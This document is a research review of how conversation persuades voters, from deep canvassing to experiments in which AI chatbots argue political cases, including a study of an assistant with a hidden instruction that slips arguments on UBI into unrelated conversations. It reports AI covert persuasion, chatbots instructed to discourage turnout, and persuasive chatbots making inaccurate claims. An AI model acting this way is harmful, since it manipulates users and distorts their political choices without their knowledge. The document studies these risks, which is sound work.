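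Canvassers can use someone else's story. In the four-city experiment, some canvassers only showed and discussed a video in which a transgender woman described a restaurant manager trying to force her to use the men's restroom. This worked about as well as conversations that added the canvasser's and voter's own experiences, although the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. In *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?*, Kalla and Broockman (2023) also favour "perspective-getting", or hearing about the experience of someone in the other group.

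Sharing a voter's demographic traits seems to help canvassers less than professionals think. *Shared Demographic Characteristics Do Not Reliably Facilitate Persuasion in Interpersonal Conversations* (Broockman, Kalla and colleagues, 2024) pooled eight experiments with 6,139 observations. In a small survey of campaign practitioners and academics, 80% expected canvassers to be more persuasive with voters of their own race. The estimated advantage in the experiments was 0.007 standard deviations, while the canvassing conversations themselves had an average effect of about 0.10. Sharing a voter's age or gender didn't help noticeably either. A chatbot therefore probably loses little persuasive power by having no race or age.

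### Why some changes last and others fade

The strength of people's prior views only partly explains how long persuasion lasts. Party loyalty is strong enough to bring voters back to their usual candidate as an election approaches. Views on immigration are also strong, yet the change in them lasted. The canvassers had those conversations between August and October 2018, just before midterm elections in which President Trump repeatedly warned voters about a caravan of migrants. A nearby election seems to undo persuasion mainly when voters can rely on a party label.

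The effect of a conversation can survive opposing arguments, but deep canvassing does not reliably produce lasting change on every issue. The gains in Miami and the four cities survived an attack advertisement. In a Los Angeles County experiment, a community organization had over 1,400 deep-canvassing conversations about reducing the number of people in jail, according to Brock-Petroshius in *Changing Dominant Carceral Attitudes*. *Can Deep Canvassing Promote Anti-Carceral Attitudes?* (2025) reports that support for the policy rose after a week, but that the effect was limited after voters saw a counter-message and again after six months.

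Many psychologists think people keep an opinion longer if they actively worked it out than if they merely absorbed it. Broockman and Kalla suggest this as one reason the Miami conversations had a lasting effect, since the canvassers asked voters to explain their views and describe any change in them. But the evidence for this from canvassing is weak. In *Listen for a change?*, good listening made participants think harder about the subject, but this had no additional effect on their attitudes, either immediately or five weeks later.

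How long persuasion lasts probably also depends on what people encounter afterwards. Santoro and Broockman (2022) arranged video calls between Democrats and Republicans who did not know each other, and told only some of them that their partner supported the other party. Those who were told became less hostile to that party, but the effect later faded. This may be because one friendly call has to compete with daily news about the opposing party.

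A conversation can also have a lasting effect without persuading anyone. Panagopoulos, Krasno and colleagues (2026), in *Pounding the Pavement*, sent canvassers to voters in Broome County, New York, after the 2016 election to argue gently for or against campaign finance regulation. The argument against regulation may have strengthened support for it. Voters who heard the side they disagreed with also came to consider the issue more important, and still did four to seven months later. This resembles the agenda-setting effect of television news, but it happened in private.

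Finally, an effect can appear to last or fade because of who answers the later surveys. Suppose canvassers talk to 100 voters, 50 of whom support a policy, and change nobody's mind, but annoy ten opponents so much that they ignore the next survey. Of the 90 who answer, 50 are supporters, or 56%. A comparison group that lost nobody would still be at 50%, so the conversations would seem to have raised support by nearly 6 points. Canvassing during the 2008 presidential race in Wisconsin did make infrequent voters less likely to answer a follow-up survey. Kalla and Broockman checked for such differences between their groups and found none. But more than 40% of the voters reached in the immigration experiment did not answer the last survey, so its result best describes the voters more willing to answer surveys.

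### How conversation carries media messages

Most political conversations are with friends and relatives, not canvassers, and these conversations pass on much of what the media report. For *Personal Influence* (1955), Elihu Katz and Paul Lazarsfeld interviewed about 800 women in Decatur, Illinois, about recent decisions on shopping, fashion, films and public affairs, and then looked for the people who had influenced them. These "opinion leaders" were mostly ordinary members of the same social circles who followed the media more closely. Katz and Lazarsfeld called the process a two-step flow, from the media to opinion leaders and from them to everyone else. They relied on people's own accounts of what had influenced them, which are less reliable evidence than a randomized experiment.

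If they were right, a broadcast also influences people who never saw it, but it reaches them in many versions because one opinion leader endorses the message and another mocks it. A chatbot could take the place of either the broadcast or the opinion leader. A user who repeats its answer at dinner acts as the opinion leader, and the answer reaches people who don't appear in the usage records. The chatbot takes over that role when someone asks it what happened in the news instead of asking a well-informed sister. One model would then replace thousands of people who disagree with each other, and any slant in it would reach all their listeners.

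Experiments can easily miss the second step, in which a voter tells other people about the conversation. If one of those people is a neighbour in the comparison group, the two groups become more alike and the measured effect shrinks. Broockman and Kalla assigned everyone in a household to the same group, which prevents this between spouses but not between neighbours.

### From a canvasser to a chatbot

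The stories that persuaded voters worked over the phone and in a video about a stranger, so a chatbot could plausibly use them too. Costello, Pennycook and colleagues tried this in *Deep Canvassing Using AI Reduces Prejudice Toward Undocumented Immigrants* and still detected an effect after five weeks.

Social pressure is harder for a chatbot to reproduce. About 70% of the voters canvassers reached for the full immigration conversation stayed to the end, even though a stranger had interrupted them. A chatbot user can leave without being rude to anyone. Politeness probably does not explain the changes in attitude, because voters reported their views later, in online surveys they had no reason to connect with the visit.

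Kalla and Broockman argue that people resist persuasion partly because changing their minds means admitting a mistake, and partly because they dislike feeling manipulated. Conceding a point to a chatbot might be easier because no other person is watching. But a user who suspects the chatbot's company of promoting a view may feel more manipulated than a voter talking to a volunteer.

A continuing relationship could matter more than any of this. Someone who consults the same chatbot every week can hear an argument again before its effect has faded, and may trust the chatbot more if its earlier advice on other subjects was good. In this respect, the chatbot is more like one of Katz and Lazarsfeld's opinion leaders than a canvasser. The canvassing experiments can't show how much a continuing relationship adds, because they tested single conversations with strangers.

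## Experiments in which an AI argues a political case

Most experiments on AI persuasion test a single conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot instructed to argue for one side. Researchers pay people to rate their support for a candidate or policy, usually from 0 to 100, exchange typed messages with the chatbot for five to fifteen minutes, and then rate their support again. In these experiments, chatbots have moved opinion by a point or two in an American presidential race and by about 10 points on British policy questions. Most, but not all, of the change fades within a month.

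The best-known early result was about conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. OpenAI's GPT-4 then responded to that evidence over three rounds of messages. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction had not faded two months later. Many psychologists had thought that evidence could hardly ever change such people's minds. The same three researchers then helped apply the method to elections.

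### Candidates and ballot measures

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025) describes an experiment in which Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned 2,306 people, before the 2024 American presidential election, to a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or one that argued for Donald Trump. Participants first named the policy or personal quality that mattered most to them, and the chatbot addressed it over three rounds of messages. The team ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The table shows how much the two chatbots' audiences differed afterwards, first on a 0–100 scale of candidate preference and then in the share who said they would vote for each candidate.

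| Election | Participants | Gap in preference | Gap in votes for the first candidate | Gap in votes for the second candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (Harris, Trump) | 2,306 | 2.9 points | 3.1 pp | 2.2 pp |
| Canada (Carney, Poilievre) | 1,530 | 10.0 points | 8.4 pp | 9.8 pp |
| Poland (Trzaskowski, Nawrocki) | 2,118 | 9.9 points | 9.5 pp | 6.3 pp |

Each of these figures is the gap between two groups that chatbots pushed in opposite directions, so one chatbot's effect is about half as large. In Canada, the pro-Carney chatbot moved people 4.6 points toward him, and the pro-Poilievre chatbot moved people 5.2 points toward him. In the United States, the share intending to vote for Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points among people who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot, and the share intending to vote for Trump rose by 1.4 percentage points among people who talked to the pro-Trump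 one.

The chatbots mostly persuaded people who had opposed the candidate they argued for. *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris, about four times the average effect of television advertisements that researchers tested in 2016 and 2020. That comparison favors the chatbot because it sets an especially responsive group against an average over all viewers, and several minutes of conversation against thirty seconds of video. Lin and colleagues were more cautious, writing in the journal's *Peer Review File* that their effects, particularly the American ones, were not much larger than those of traditional advertisements.

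People who already supported the chatbot's candidate had less room to change their preference, but they became more likely to say they would vote. Their stated likelihood of voting rose by 2.6 points after a conversation with the pro-Trump chatbot and by 2.4 after one with the pro-Harris chatbot. The researchers had also told each chatbot to discourage the other candidate's supporters from voting, but this had no detectable effect.

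A fourth experiment, on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs, produced the largest shifts. Among 193 people without extreme views on the measure, those who heard the chatbot argue for it ended up 22.7 points more favourable than those who heard it argue against. Among 99 strong opponents, the chatbot raised support by 14.8 points compared with a control group, though the small sample means the margin of error is about 9 points. This fits Kalla and Broockman's finding that canvassers change votes on ballot measures more easily than votes in contests between parties' candidates.

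It is less clear why Canadians and Poles moved so much more than Americans. Lin and colleagues suggest that Americans had already heard so much about Trump that a few more facts made little difference. Kalla and Broockman explain the failure of late canvassing in the same way. But Canadian and Polish voters had also been through a national campaign and had party labels to guide them. The difference was large enough that one of the journal's reviewers suspected the research design was partly responsible. Until someone runs the same experiment in more countries, neither the American figure nor the Canadian one can be treated as typical of elections in general.

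### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Lin and colleagues also told some chatbots to avoid facts and evidence. The gap in preference between the two groups fell from 10.0 to 4.2 points in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland. Without facts, the pro-Nawrocki chatbot even moved Nawrocki's own supporters 3.3 points toward his opponent. A reviewer pointed out that the instruction also forbade "rationality" and "critical thinking", so the experiment shows the value of reasoned argument in general rather than of facts alone.

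*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) was a much larger study of what makes AI persuasive. In it, 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes, and a typical version of the chatbot moved people 9.4 points toward its side.

Personalization contributed very little. Giving the model information about the participant, such as age, party and reasons for the initial opinion, added 0.43 points on average and never more than 1 point. In Poland, Lin and colleagues found no significant loss of persuasiveness when their chatbot stopped tailoring its arguments, but their margin of error was about 4.5 points, so the British result is much stronger evidence. Even without personalization, a chatbot has to respond to what its user types, but these results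 give little support to the common fear that AI will persuade people by exploiting what it knows about them.

Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computation used to train them. Post-training, the later stage in which a company shapes how its model responds, could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also trained a model to predict which of at least 12 draft replies would be most persuasive, and sent the participant that reply. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, which matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A group could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without a leading company's cooperation.

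Hackenburg and colleagues then compared eight ways of arguing. A chatbot told to supply facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for one told only to be as persuasive as possible. One told to imitate deep canvassing moved them by less than 8.3 points. These results are nearly the reverse of those in the immigration canvassing experiment, where facts and arguments had no detectable effect unless canvassers and voters also exchanged experiences.

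The number of facts offered may be part of the explanation. A canvasser with five minutes can offer only a few, whereas the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when asked for information. Across the eight ways of arguing, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Timing may matter too, since the canvassing researchers waited at least a week before measuring opinions, while Hackenburg and colleagues measured most of theirs immediately. Costello, Pennycook and colleagues found that deep canvassing by AI can still work for some purposes, such as reducing prejudice toward undocumented immigrants.

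### How much the conversation itself adds

Some of the British participants read a 200-word AI-written message instead of having a conversation. Conversation was 2.94 points (41%) more persuasive than the message with GPT-4o, and 3.60 points (52%) more persuasive with GPT-4.5. These figures imply that the message alone, which participants were paid to read, moved them by about 7 points, roughly two thirds of the effect of a conversation.

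Even the remaining third may come partly or entirely from extra information rather than the back-and-forth, because seven replies can hold many more claims than 200 words. An experiment that gave readers the same claims in a single long article could separate the two effects.

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports two American studies of controversial issues, in which neither interactive conversations nor messages tailored to the recipient were clearly more persuasive than a generic message. These results agree with the British ones on tailoring but not on conversation.

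The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because "not clearly more persuasive" is consistent with a modest advantage. If opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points, a study needs about 1,100 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference. Recording people's opinions beforehand, as most of these studies do, lowers that number, but the difference between two persuasive formats is still much harder to detect than the effect of either one. Hackenburg and colleagues say the earlier studies that conflict with theirs were smaller.

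The purpose of the conversations also differed. Argyle and colleagues used interaction to make people think the issue through for themselves, while the British chatbots mostly used it to deliver arguments. If people are persuaded mainly by information, prompting them to reflect would add little. That would also fit the experiment in which canvassers' attentive listening made people think harder without changing their attitudes further. The American issues were also controversial, and people may already have known the arguments. Sample size, purpose and subject could all have contributed, and the two papers are not enough to tell which did.

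### Persuasion and accuracy

The chatbots that offered the most information also tended to get more of it wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web search to rate 466,769 claims, after checking that its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to argue using information, 62% of its claims were rated accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimate that a chatbot combining all the most persuasive features would move the average person by 15.9 points and people who initially disagreed by 26.5, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

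After accounting for the total number of claims in a conversation, the researchers found no sign that inaccurate claims made it more persuasive. They also told one model to invent information, and it became no more persuasive, though this is a weak test because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, an author of both the British and the election studies, says in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. A model told to keep producing facts may make inaccurate claims because it runs out of accurate ones.

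Vargiu and Nai (2025), who reviewed the election study for the journal, note in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made substantially more inaccurate claims in all three countries. The study's researchers had told the chatbots to stick to facts, so they did not intend this difference. The additional inaccurate claims did not make the right-leaning chatbots more persuasive.

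Opponents and journalists rarely see private answers, so it is mostly up to users to catch such errors, and they seem to be poor judges. In a later set of experiments with British participants, there was almost no relation between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and whether people felt that the persuader had made things up (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). People also felt that they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

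### Chatbots against expert humans

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had participants chat by text with either one of several leading AI models or a human persuader, without telling them which. The human persuaders included ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, canvassers from a British fundraising firm, and debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The table shows each group's effect compared with a non-political chat, and the AI's lead over that group.

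| Human persuaders | Number | Effect on opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

When each persuader's effect was estimated separately, no human did better than the AI after allowing for chance. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to the various groups of humans.

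In the coaching, 43 debaters spent eight hours with a tool that let them argue with the AI that had beaten them, see which of their own conversations had been persuasive, and read what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made about 50% more claims, but they became only 1 point more persuasive, a difference that could be due to chance.

The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when the researchers held it to similar reply lengths and delays. Without those limits, it wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. With them, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and the difference between it and the debaters was 0.0 points, give or take 1.7. Sentence for sentence, the models seem to have been about as persuasive as very good debaters, and they won by supplying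 more material in the time available.

No such limit applies to a commercial chatbot, so its advantage over a human is still real, but this result shows how that advantage could disappear in daily life. At 294 words per reply, a conversation of six or seven turns contains about 1,900 words of argument. People paid to take part have a reason to read all of it, but someone who asks about a rent cap while waiting for a bus may read only the first paragraph.

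The conditions also favored the AI. Canvassers usually talk to people in person, and none of the human persuaders knew the participants. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that the AI's lead may not extend to people whom the audience already knows and trusts. They had also disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, which prevented the debaters from using prepared answers.

### How long the effects last

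All the figures above come from surveys taken minutes after the conversation. The most reliable figures for one month later come from the 2025 British experiments with GPT-4o, where between 36% and 42% of the initial effect remained.

Lin and colleagues surveyed their American participants again after more than a month, and 84% responded. They estimate that about a third of the change in candidate preference remained, but this deserves some doubt because they compared each person's change during the conversation with the same person's change a month later, rather than comparing the two groups. If someone whose usual answer is 60 carelessly clicks 50 in the first survey and then answers 60 twice, that looks like a lasting 10-point change, although nobody persuaded them. Controlling statistically for the first answer, as Lin and colleagues did, does not remove this problem. Comparing the two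 groups directly avoids it, and puts the remaining effect at 26% of the original, too small to distinguish from zero with the number of people who returned.

The experiment comparing the AI with human experts has the longest follow-up. In September 2026, the researchers surveyed 2,782 of the participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (with a margin of error of about 1.5). The human experts' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is consistent with no effect.

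These results suggest that the effect fades quickly at first and then more slowly. If it kept shrinking to 40% of its size every month, only 1% would remain after five months, but about 14% remained after a median of ten months. The comparison is rough because the two sets of experiments used different models and issues, but Hill and colleagues found a similar pattern for presidential advertising, whose effect decayed rapidly but left a small lasting remainder.

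The remaining effect of 1.9 points is small compared with the initial 13 points, but respectable for political persuasion. If the standard deviation is 25 points, it equals about 0.08 standard deviations, the same as the effect of the immigration canvassing after four and a half months. The chatbots' immediate effects look far larger than those of canvassers partly because researchers measured them much sooner.

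None of these follow-ups tested whether repeated conversations would renew the effect, or whether people would get used to the chatbot's arguments and stop being persuaded by them.

### From opinions to actions

Elections depend on what people do as well as what they think. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Signing meant going to a separate website, entering a name and email address, and agreeing to receive messages from the organization behind the petition. Compared with a chat on a neutral subject, the conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

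The chatbots that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. Arguing with information about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for increasing support for a petition, but it was the worst for getting people to sign, raising the signing rate by 16.2 points. A chatbot that could combine all the strategies, including asking people to plan when they would act and starting with small commitments, raised it by 23.7 points. Across the strategies and models, the researchers found no correlation between the effect on opinion and the effect on signing, but with only 15 conditions in the first experiment and eight in the second, they could easily have missed a moderate correlation.

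Stronger evidence that the two effects differ is that opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the additional signatures came mainly from people who had. In the American election experiment, too, opponents changed their preference and supporters became more willing to vote. Television advertising also seems to work partly by changing who turns out. A chatbot could therefore affect an election result without changing many minds if it mobilized one side more than the other.

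The contest with human experts included a test with real money. After a conversation about Save the Children, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control group, those who had talked to the AI gave an average of 21 pence more, and those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave 7 pence more. The fundraisers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Four and a half months later, the researchers offered participants a new bonus, and neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

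Signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus takes a minute, and participants were asked to do so immediately after the conversation. Voting takes more effort and usually happens days or weeks after a conversation, when most of the effect may have worn off. In the election studies, the researchers told participants about the experiment's purpose before election day to avoid influencing the vote, so these studies did not measure how anyone voted.

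### Warnings and suspicion

AI persuasion does not seem to depend on hiding the AI's involvement or intent. Participants in the election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to a press summary by Nature Asia (2025). Hackenburg and colleagues note in their paper on expert humans that labelling a message as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive in earlier research.

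Suspicion of political bias has more effect. The political scientists Matthew DiGiuseppe and Joshua Robison found that warning people of a chatbot's bias reduced its persuasion by 28%, which would cut a 10-point effect to about 7. Fox News also still persuaded viewers after its politics had become obvious.

Publicity about a biased chatbot would thus weaken its influence without ending it, and only once somebody had discovered the bias.

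### What paid conversations cannot show

Because the researchers paid for the conversations, these experiments say almost nothing about how often people would start one themselves.

In the 2025 British experiments, participants could stop after two turns and still be paid, but they averaged seven, which is some evidence that they were not talking only for the money. However, they had signed up for a survey, set aside the time and agreed to discuss whatever subject the researchers chose. Hackenburg and colleagues say that people's limited attention is perhaps the most important constraint on AI persuasion outside the laboratory. Lin and colleagues add that the opposing candidate's supporters, who responded most, would be the hardest to get to talk to a campaign's chatbot. An assistant that people already use for other things would not have this problem, although its company would have to risk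 slanting it.

The participants also differ from the people who would start such conversations themselves, and it is unclear in which direction this biases the results. Lin and colleagues found larger effects among people who trusted AI more, and regular chatbot users may well be more trusting than average. The effects were smaller among more politically involved people, who are probably the most likely to bring up politics. Both findings are tentative because they come from exploratory analyses.

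The experimental setting was also artificial. Participants heard only one side before giving their second rating, with no opposing chatbot, news report or sceptical relative to answer it. Vargiu and Nai point out that in a real campaign many contrasting messages compete for attention, and people can ignore any source they like. The chatbots also had instructions to win the argument. An ordinary assistant usually doesn't, and might answer a question about a rent cap by listing arguments on both sides.

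Velez and colleagues relaxed some of these conditions by studying people who used a chatbot for their own purposes over eight weeks, and their results were much weaker.

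## Experiments with chatbots in ordinary use

For eight weeks in 2026, more than a thousand American voters used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of one economic policy whenever it had an opening in a conversation. Their opinions moved about a tenth as far as those of people who had a single open argument with a chatbot. In other studies, chatbots built to inform voters rather than persuade them raised knowledge and had no clear effect on votes. Most of these studies, however, were too small to detect a shift that could decide a close election.

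### An assistant with a hidden instruction

Velez and colleagues built their own chatbot platform, with web search, voice and other features of commercial products, so that they could control what it told users. They emailed nearly 5 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. Participants who already used another chatbot could provide a file describing their preferences. For four weeks, the researchers paid participants to do ordinary tasks with the assistant, such as planning a trip or checking a political claim, so that they would get used to it. Average trust in the assistant rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

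In August, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of these people into three groups. Two groups, totaling 1,738 people, kept the unmodified assistant. The other 1,422 people got an assistant with a hidden instruction to argue against each person's view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular, unconditional government payment to everyone. The assistant could raise UBI only where it fitted naturally, such as in a conversation about jobs or taxes, and no more than once per conversation. Stealth persuasion means slipping an argument into conversations about something else, as this assistant did. All participants earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, on any subject.

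After eight weeks, everyone answered three questions about UBI. One of the groups given the unmodified assistant then talked to a chatbot that openly argued against their view, as in a typical survey experiment, while everyone else chatted about autumn. They all then answered the questions again. This let the researchers compare stealth and overt persuasion on the same issue, among people recruited the same way. The table gives the effects, with 95% ranges in brackets. The hypothetical vote is on a payment of $1,500 a month.

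| Outcome | Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to UBI | 0.034 SD (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 SD (0.31 to 0.41) |
| The same, on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Hypothetical vote | 1 pp (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 pp (16.9 to 24.9) |

The stealth effect on attitudes is barely distinguishable from zero, and only in a one-sided test. The effect on votes is even less certain. It could be zero, or it could be more than 3 points, which would be large in a national election.

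The tenfold difference also depends on when the researchers measured each effect. They measured the overt effect within minutes, while many of the stealth arguments were weeks old by the final survey. In the British experiments, about 40% of the effect of an overt conversation remained after a month. If the same were true here, the overt effect would shrink from 0.36 to about 0.14, or four times the stealth effect. A company could also keep a hidden instruction running until election day. Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks later to see how long both effects lasted, but cancelled it because the stealth effect was so small.

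The effect also did not visibly build up over time. The researchers asked one of the UBI questions every week and detected no difference in any of the seven weekly surveys between people with the persuasive assistant and people without it. This assistant seldom had an opportunity to renew its effect, whereas a slanted news channel can do so every evening.

### Rare openings and weak messages

Velez and colleagues had expected nearly everyone in the stealth group to encounter UBI, but after five weeks only a third had. For all three groups, they then added an economic news story to the platform's daily digest and a set of suggested economic topics to its home page. By the end, 60% of the stealth group had seen at least one mention. At the earlier pace, reaching that many people would have taken 11 more weeks. The assistant raised UBI in only about 3.4% of its conversations with the stealth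 group. It did so more often when it had to argue for UBI than against it, because favourable arguments were easier to fit in.

The effect may have been small because the message rarely reached people, or because its arguments were weak even when it did. To separate these explanations, the researchers estimated how much the message influenced the people who received it.

Simply comparing people who heard an argument about UBI with people who didn't would be misleading, because what users say affects whether the chatbot gets a chance to make the argument. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) gives the example of a 40-year-old therapist and a 22-year-old internet troll, who are unlikely to have the same conversation even if both get an uncivil chatbot.

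Velez and colleagues instead used the method from the tram example, starting from the intent-to-treat effect of 0.034 standard deviations. They measured the share of people who had at least one conversation in which the assistant argued its assigned side, a stricter test than a mention. The hidden instruction raised that share by 51 percentage points. If the instruction could change opinions only through such conversations, about half of the group must account for the whole effect. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives roughly 0.07 standard deviations. The researchers' more exact figure is 0.068, with a range from 0 to 0.136.

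The assumption may not be quite right. Some replies mentioned UBI without taking the assigned side, and if those replies also moved people toward that side, 0.068 is too high.

Even so, 0.068 is less than a fifth of the effect of an overt conversation, which was about 0.36. The stealth effect was small more because the messages were weak than because some people never received one. Reaching everyone would have roughly doubled the average effect across the whole group, whereas making each message as strong as an overt conversation would have multiplied it by about five, to about 0.18.

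One likely reason is that the AI said less about UBI in the stealth conversations. In a typical stealth conversation that mentioned UBI, the sentences naming it totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the overt conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments suggest that an AI persuades largely by supplying many facts, and 54 words leave little room for them.

Another reason seems to be that the effect fades. About a quarter of participants had a conversation with an opening for UBI in the 24 hours before completing the final survey. Among them, the estimated effect on those who received the message was 0.14 standard deviations, or two fifths of the overt effect. Among people with an opening in the previous seven days, it was 0.087. This evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers chose these subgroups after seeing the results and people who talk about money the day before a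 survey may be unusual.

Hearing the argument more often didn't seem to make it more persuasive. Velez and colleagues replayed participants' conversations from the first four weeks to predict who would give the assistant the most opportunities to make the argument. The top third later had an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations and the bottom third 0.78, but the effect was no larger in the top third. Both averages are far below daily exposure, so heavy repetition remains untested.

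### A hidden instruction on the subject of the conversation

The same platform was more persuasive when participants had to discuss the subject. In the third week, before the UBI experiment began, the researchers paid participants to talk with the assistant about social media. The assistant had a hidden instruction to argue to a random half of them that social media is good for mental health, and it gave the others a balanced account.

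Participants who heard the one-sided case became 0.17 standard deviations more favourable to social media than those who heard the balanced one. The difference fell to 0.10 after three weeks, to between 0.06 and 0.08 after five to eight weeks, and to 0.03 by the ninth week, when it was too small to distinguish from zero.

Participants did not know about this instruction either, so secrecy alone can't explain why the UBI arguments had so little effect. This test is closer than the other to what would happen if someone asked a slanted chatbot about a rent cap, because the user raises the subject and the whole answer is about it. The comparison with a balanced answer is also realistic, because someone using an unslanted chatbot would still get an answer.

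The result is less alarming when broken down by question. Participants became less likely to agree that too much social media harms young people or that scientists consider it harmful, and the second change was still detectable after eight weeks. Their support for banning under-16s from social media, the only policy in the survey, fell by 0.045 standard deviations, which could be chance. The researchers had not registered this test in advance, and they had to pay people to bring up the subject.

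They also checked that the AI models could argue about UBI. In a separate experiment with 1,000 people, one overt conversation moved opinion by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek V3.2, the platform's default model, and by 0.82 with Claude Sonnet 5, which users could choose instead.

### What users noticed

At the end of the eight weeks, people who had used the persuasive assistant were slightly more likely to say that it felt biased and was trying to persuade them. Both ratings were a little over 0.1 points higher on a five-point scale. These people were also slightly less willing to recommend the assistant or continue using it. The researchers asked these questions only once, so it is unclear whether suspicion had grown steadily or came from a single clumsy remark.

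These results are fairly weak evidence for Velez and colleagues' warning that stealth persuasion could drive users away. Users' trust in the platform did not detectably fall, and they sent about as many messages as everyone else, although they had a financial reason to continue. A difference of 0.12 points could mean that about one user in eight moved one step along the scale. That seems unlikely to hurt a popular product much, but a few suspicious users among millions would be enough to test the chatbot and publish their findings.

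Overt persuasion would be riskier. It raised people's ratings of the chatbot's bias and persuasive intent by more than a standard deviation each, about ten times the increase for the stealth assistant. The researchers also generated overtly persuasive replies to 437 messages that had received stealth replies, and scored both with a model trained to predict which answers people prefer. The stealth reply scored higher two thirds of the time.

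### Would a real company do better or worse?

Several features of the experiment made persuasion easier than usual. UBI is not prominent in American politics, and both Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders have endorsed similar ideas, so many people have no settled view on it. UBI also relates to everyday worries about work and money. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations on the platform, compared with 0.04% for abortion. The researchers also paid people to keep talking and then steered them toward economic subjects. A company trying to change views on abortion in the same way would have far fewer opportunities and would face much more stubborn opinions.

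Other features made persuasion harder. The instruction was deliberately restrained, and another model deleted some closing paragraphs where the mention of UBI seemed forced. The researchers changed only the instructions, whereas a company could train its model to persuade, and such training made a substantial difference in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. A company could also favour biased sources in its search results. Participants knew they were in a study and that they might see persuasive material. They had also used the assistant for only a month, while many people have used a commercial chatbot for years.

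People might become more receptive to a chatbot as they grow familiar with it. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days and reported being more inclined to follow its advice over time, though personalization brought no overall advantage. The study did not test political persuasion.

A company could also tilt answers about several policies, such as taxes, crime and schools, toward the same party. Users would then encounter the slant far more often than participants encountered UBI. Velez and colleagues point out that this would give auditors more chances to catch it. Their experiment can't show how much it would change votes, because many small slants toward a party may have quite a different effect from one argument about one policy.

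The participants also differed from typical voters. About half were Democrats and 16% were Republicans. Their turnout in 2024 was 83%, compared with 72% among all registered voters in the three states.

### Chatbots that inform voters

A chatbot without a hidden purpose could also change votes by telling people things they did not know. Ash, Galletta and Opocher tested this in *BallotBot* during California's November 2024 referendums. Their chatbot answered questions using only the state's official 144-page voter guide. They assigned each of 1,463 voters one of three propositions, which would raise the minimum wage, allow more rent control or increase penalties for some theft and drug crimes. During a quiz, half could consult the chatbot and the other half could consult the online guide.

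People using BallotBot answered 89% of the difficult questions correctly, compared with 76% for those using the guide. They were also about half as likely to be highly certain of a wrong answer. BallotBot made no difference on easy questions, whose answers were near the beginning of the guide. A week later, everyone took another quiz without help, and the two groups scored almost exactly the same.

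Participants could keep using their source after the first quiz, and Ash and colleagues sent them a reminder with a link. Only about one in seven BallotBot users returned to it that week, a similar share to the guide's. BallotBot made people somewhat more curious during the survey, since 12% of its users clicked through to information about the other propositions, compared with 7% of guide users.

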